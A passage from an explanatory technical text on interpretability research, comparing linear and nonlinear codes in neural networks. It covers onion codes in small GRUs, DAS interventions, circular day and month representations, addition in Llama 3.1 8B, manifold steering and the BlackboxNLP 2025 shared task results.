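Csordás and colleagues first tested the hypothesis that each position has its own linear subspace, using a form of DAS that learns a rotation and assigns each rotated coordinate to at most one position. When this failed on smaller networks, they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. Finally, they tried an onion intervention, which learns a vector for each symbol and a scale for each position. To replace a symbol, it adds the difference between the new and old symbols' vectors, multiplied by the scale for that position.

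The table gives the average accuracy over five training runs. All the networks could do the task, with accuracies of 95% for the smallest, 97% for the next smallest and 100% for the rest.

| Neurons | One subspace per position | One subspace per neighbouring pair | Onion intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
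| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The first and last columns are not quite comparable, because the test for single positions replaced about half the symbols at once, whereas the onion intervention replaced one. But the test for neighbouring pairs also replaced one symbol at a time, and it still failed on the two smallest networks. DAS can work on small networks, since the subspaces for neighbouring pairs reached 95% in 64-neuron networks trained without receiving their own outputs.

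The onion intervention also reached 94% in the largest networks, which have a separate linear subspace for each position, so a high score does not by itself establish an onion code. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this happens because the gates in all the networks close in order as the sequence is read. The intervention learns a separate scale for each neuron, so it can reproduce that order even when each neuron stores only certain positions.

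Other evidence therefore matters more for the small networks. In a 64-neuron network, all the gates close gradually together, as the onion code requires, while in a 1,024-neuron network the gates of different neurons close sharply at different positions. When the researchers fixed the scaling parameters so that the scale no longer decayed exponentially, the onion intervention reached only 21%. They built a toy model with a fixed decay of 0.4 per position, and all five copies learned the task perfectly, so the code is at least sufficient for the task.

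### Complexity limits on the onion code

For a 64-neuron network, the onion intervention has 2,176 parameters, made up of 30 symbol vectors of 64 numbers each and four scaling parameters per neuron. A rotation of the same layer has 2,016 free parameters, so by this count the onion intervention is only slightly more complex than the linear map that failed.

The count leaves out the work of recovering the symbols from the hidden state, which a full alignment map has to do. The experiment took the old and new symbols from the known sequences instead. Csordás and colleagues describe a full map that uses a trained probe to remove the symbols one by one and keeps the remainder as an extra coordinate. The probe recovered 97% of sequences from the 64-neuron networks, so the map is only approximately invertible. They show that a swap with this map makes the same edit as the onion intervention if the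 probe decodes the symbols correctly.

The inverse of the map is a weighted sum, so only the reading step is nonlinear. The edit that changes b to a at the second position is the same whatever the other symbols are. The map therefore cannot produce the right output by treating each pair of inputs separately, as the triviality theorem's map does. An untrained network would almost certainly fail the test, because a fixed edit could not make it repeat the remaining symbols correctly. Csordás and colleagues did not report this comparison.

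Limiting the map's computation gives a less favourable answer. The probe performs much the same peeling as the network does to produce its output. A stand-alone linear model could also give the correct answer to any swap from the raw base and source sequences, since it only has to copy symbols. The network would therefore get no credit for the onion code under the test based on Aaronson's proposal. The largest networks would get none for their linear codes either, so the test is unsuitable for a task that consists entirely of memory. Fitting reversible networks of different sizes to the small GRUs would show where their complexity–accuracy frontier rises, but nobody appears to have done so.

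### Who can read an onion code

Whether the onion code passes a readability rule depends on what counts as the next component. Csordás and colleagues trained several readers to recover the whole sequence from the final state of 64-neuron networks. The last column is for networks trained without receiving their own outputs. These networks did not learn an onion code.

| Reader | Networks with an onion code | Networks trained without their own outputs |
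|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 89% |
| MLP | 4% | 95% |
| GRU that does not receive its outputs | 25% | 98% |
| GRU that receives its outputs | 98% | 100% |
| Onion probe | 97% | 96% |

A rule that allows only a linear layer or a small MLP would reject the code, even though the network relies on it to do the task. The two-symbol version suggests why reading every position at once is hard. With nine positions, there are 512 possible sequences, and their states lie along a line. The ninth symbol changes between each state and the next, 511 times in all. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units would need at least 510 units to follow those changes, whereas peeling reaches the ninth symbol in nine simple steps.

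The architectural bottleneck principle favours a reader with the same feedback as the network, so the code counts as readable. But that reader runs the entire output phase, which comes close to treating all later processing as one component. In the retina discussion above, that choice made nearly every variable readable. It is easier to defend here because the network's own weights perform the same steps.

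The last column supports the general idea behind the rule. Networks that could not remove symbols one at a time during output learned codes from which a linear reader recovers most sequences. So the code that training produces seems to depend on what the later steps can read.

### Use and held-out tests on the onion code

The final state is the only connection between the input and the output, so the network must use the sequence stored there. In the two-symbol example, a correct edit also produces a state that exactly matches a natural one. It is unknown how close the learned edits come to natural states in the trained networks.

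Ablation is harder to interpret. If we remove the b from the state for a, b, a, we get (1.25, 0). The network first outputs a and is left with (0.25, 0). It outputs a again, subtracts 0.5 and is left with (−0.25, 0), so its third output is b. Removing the second symbol has also changed the third output, even though the third symbol's contribution was still in the state. A researcher who expected only the second output to change would wrongly conclude that the removed b encodes both positions. Replacing a symbol avoids the problem because the network still has a symbol's contribution to subtract at each step.

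The onion intervention passed an ordinary held-out test on sequences that did not occur in training. The training set had one million of the almost 20 trillion full-length sequences possible with nine positions and 30 symbols, so memorising whole sequences would not help. The map can't handle a new symbol, because it has to learn each symbol's vector. A harder test that it could pass would leave certain combinations out of training, such as one symbol in the fourth position, and then test that edit. A true onion code should allow this because it combines a vector learned from other positions with a scale learned from other symbols.

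### Curves inside linear subspaces

A linear map can be enough to swap a value whose code is curved, as with the days of the week. If the days lie at equal steps around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), then Wednesday is at about (−0.22, 0.97). Replacing only Monday's first coordinate with Wednesday's gives (−0.22, 0), a point near the centre that represents no day. Replacing both coordinates gives Wednesday exactly. The day therefore needs a two-dimensional subspace, which a rotation can find, and swapping that subspace leaves everything outside it unchanged.

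In an onion code, any subspace that carries the second symbol also carries other symbols, so swapping a larger subspace cannot replace that symbol alone. Similarly, for the product of two signs from the section on readability, swapping the plane that holds the product also replaces the individual signs. Both codes are nonlinear under the definition used here. A circle in its own plane counts as a multidimensional linear code, even though its values lie on a curve.

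Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. A circle cannot be split into independent parts because its first coordinate restricts the possible values of the second. They describe their circles as linear because each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, and as nonlinear only because that subspace has more than one dimension.

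They tested the circles on questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. To change the starting day or month, they moved the hidden state to another point on the circle and set the rest of the state to its average across prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state. The averaging stops other parts of the state from restoring the original day, but it also removes any other information held there. The experiment therefore shows that the circle is sufficient to encode the day, but it doesn't test whether a swap would preserve the other information.

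Engels and colleagues also moved Mistral's state to points inside and outside the circle, and the model's answer depended mainly on the angle. A later linear layer can still identify the day without computing an angle, by scoring each day along its own direction so that the correct day scores highest. Circles therefore pass a linear readability rule. They also pass a complexity limit, since specifying a plane in the 4,096-dimensional state of Llama 3.1 8B takes 8,188 numbers, about twice as many as a single direction.

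A model can nevertheless contain a circle without using it as expected. GPT-2 also arranges days and months in circles, but it answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly, about as many as guessing would get.

### Base-10 addition in Llama

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does not move halfway round a circle of twelve, as one might guess.

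Linear DAS was used to locate the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer at the last word position of the prompt. The subspaces had eight dimensions for months and weekdays, and sixteen for hours and ordinary addition. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping either input in the calendar and clock tasks gave an IIA above 95%. After the MLP, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while the IIA for the answer reached 100%. The MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs.

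Swaps between month questions cannot show whether the answer's subspace holds "February" or 14, because either would lead to the same month. To test which it holds, the researchers copied the subspace from month questions into ordinary addition problems. If it held only the month, the model could not distinguish 2 from 14. The model output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never output a month. For month questions that the model had answered wrongly, this procedure recovered the correct sum 63% of the time. Copying a sum from an addition problem into a calendar or clock question produced the corresponding answer at least 40% of the time.

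This held-out test changes the task itself. It uses no nonlinear map, and it rejects a claim that had a perfect score on the original task.

The model encodes the sum itself in a curved code, placing it on several circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, the number 14 occupies the same point as 4, but the circle with period 20 separates them. A circle with period 12 would put 14 and 2 at the same point. The researchers could not reliably find such a circle at the last position until layers 22 to 25, after the addition. A model that adds this way may not need a separate carry, which would fit the earlier evidence that the carry found in Llama was a parasite feature.

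Feucht and colleagues ran two tests of whether the model uses the circles. First, they fitted the circles on ordinary addition and used them to move the state in the other tasks towards a different sum. The answers changed as predicted, but only after they made the circles' radii ten times as large as normal, so this evidence comes from unnatural states. Second, they identified 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP that write to the sum's subspace. Removing them reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in that MLP instead left accuracy at 86%. The ablations are stronger evidence that the model normally uses this mechanism, although they test the neurons that write the code and not the subspace alone.

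### Steering along a curve

Curvature matters more when an intervention passes through intermediate values. On the circle of days, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes close to the centre, while the route along the circle passes Tuesday and Wednesday. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared these two kinds of route in Llama 3.1 8B:

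1. They reduced the hidden states of one layer to 64 dimensions and averaged the states of prompts with the same answer.
2. They fitted a smooth curve through these averages.
3. They moved the state from one answer to another, either along the curve or in a straight line.
4. At 50 points on each route, they measured how far the model's output probabilities were from those it gives on normal prompts.

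| Answers | Total distance along the curve | Total distance along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Along the curve, the model's top answer moved through neighbouring values in order, whereas along the straight line it jumped between distant values. The researchers also searched for hidden states that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. The resulting paths followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did, although the search was limited to 32 of the 64 dimensions used to fit the curve.

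These results do not show that the variables' code is nonlinear in the way the onion code is. The curved and straight routes start and end at the same points, and an interchange intervention goes directly to the end point. A linear subspace that contains the curve could therefore give perfect IIA, however badly the straight route behaves between those points.

In another experiment, researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave a language model a long random walk over them. The model arranged the words on a curved surface. Moving along one coordinate of this surface changed the horizontal position and left the vertical position almost unchanged, while steering in a straight line produced jumps. But the researchers only tested straight lines between averages, not subspaces fitted by DAS, so a linear map might still separate horizontal from vertical position.

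Wurgaft and colleagues propose using coordinates on such curves and surfaces as the variables in causal abstraction. Because the curve is fitted to natural states, a map cannot choose arbitrary hidden states to obtain the right output. This would exclude the triviality theorem's map. It would also exclude the false gender rule when all the subjects are singular, as the counterfactual latent loss does. It would not exclude the false XOR claim about the AND network, because the swaps there produce only natural states. The proposal has not been tested on intermediate variables, since all the experiments change the answer itself. Fitting the curve also requires knowing how the variable's values are ordered.

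### Nonlinear variables in pretrained language models

In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote that no pretrained large language model was known to hold a causal variable in a nonlinear code. They set aside the onion code because it comes from small networks trained on one task, and Engels and colleagues' circles because they are linear but multidimensional. They also mentioned a GPT model trained on the board game Othello, in which early work found a nonlinear representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues later found a linear one by labelling each piece as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white, which shows that a code can appear nonlinear because researchers chose the wrong variable.

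More recent work has challenged the assumption of linearity without clearly supplying a counterexample. *Parasite Features* (Sutter and colleagues) cites growing evidence that networks encode information nonlinearly, including the onion code and work on numbers arranged in a helix. But a helix, like a circle, can lie entirely in a low-dimensional linear subspace. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) groups the hidden states of nine language models into curved clusters. It uses the clusters to compare layers and models, not to intervene, so the clusters do not establish which variables the models use.

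For a convincing counterexample, researchers would have to show that linear swaps fail at every useful subspace size, that a nonlinear edit changes the variable and preserves the others, and that the model relies on the variable in normal operation. A curved picture or a failed linear probe would not be enough. The onion study met most of these conditions because the task was simple enough for the researchers to guess the code.

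### The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

Nonlinear methods have also been scored on variables whose codes are unknown. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which one team submitted two extensions of DAS. The competition used *MIB* (Mueller and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that includes linear DAS as a baseline.

The team's nonlinear featurizer adds an MLP during training. It multiplies the input by a learned matrix, applies GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU), multiplies by a second matrix, and applies tanh, which maps every number to between −1 and 1. The simpler method, an orthogonal projection with tanh, omits the MLP.

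The table gives the IIA averaged over layers and types of swap, with the best layer in brackets. In the first three rows, the aim is to change one fact about a city and preserve the others. In the multiple-choice tasks, the variables are the position of the correct answer and the letter the model outputs.

| Variable and model | Linear DAS | Orthogonal with tanh | Nonlinear featurizer |
|---|---|---|---|
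| Continent, Llama 3.1 8B | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country, Llama 3.1 8B | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language, Llama 3.1 8B | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Carry in addition, Llama 3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | Not submitted |
| Answer position, Llama 3.1 8B | 77 (91) | Not submitted | 81 (94) |
| Answer letter, Llama 3.1 8B | 94 (100) | Not submitted | 95 (100) |
| Answer position, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |
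| Answer letter, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |

The gains on city facts average 8 to 12 points, but the two methods score almost the same. If the variables had a nonlinear code that only a flexible map could decode, we would expect the MLP to help more.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that tanh reveals a nonlinear code. Suppose a map rotates the state and applies tanh to each coordinate, and its inverse undoes both steps exactly. Swapping tanh(z) and then undoing the tanh gives back the source's z, just as swapping z under the rotation alone would, so the tanh cannot change the result of any swap. A higher score than the rotation's would have to come from better fitting or another difference in the setup. If the inverse does not undo the tanh, the method writes distorted values into the state and is no longer an invertible alignment map.

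The MLP raises a similar question because it was used only during training, so the final map may be an ordinary projection. If it is, its success would be evidence that a linear subspace isolates the variable and that standard DAS had failed to find the best one.

The competition included only one of the four checks, a held-out test on new examples of the same tasks. The benchmark has a stricter test with unseen names for indirect object identification, but the team submitted nothing for that task. The report gives no scores for untrained models, no curve of accuracy against map complexity, no test of what later layers could read, and no ablation. Arad and colleagues themselves call for more controls, because a flexible featurizer might learn the variable instead of finding it in the model. Running both methods on an untrained copy of Llama would be a first step. Comparing the trained maps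 with and without tanh would show whether the nonlinearity contributes to the swaps.
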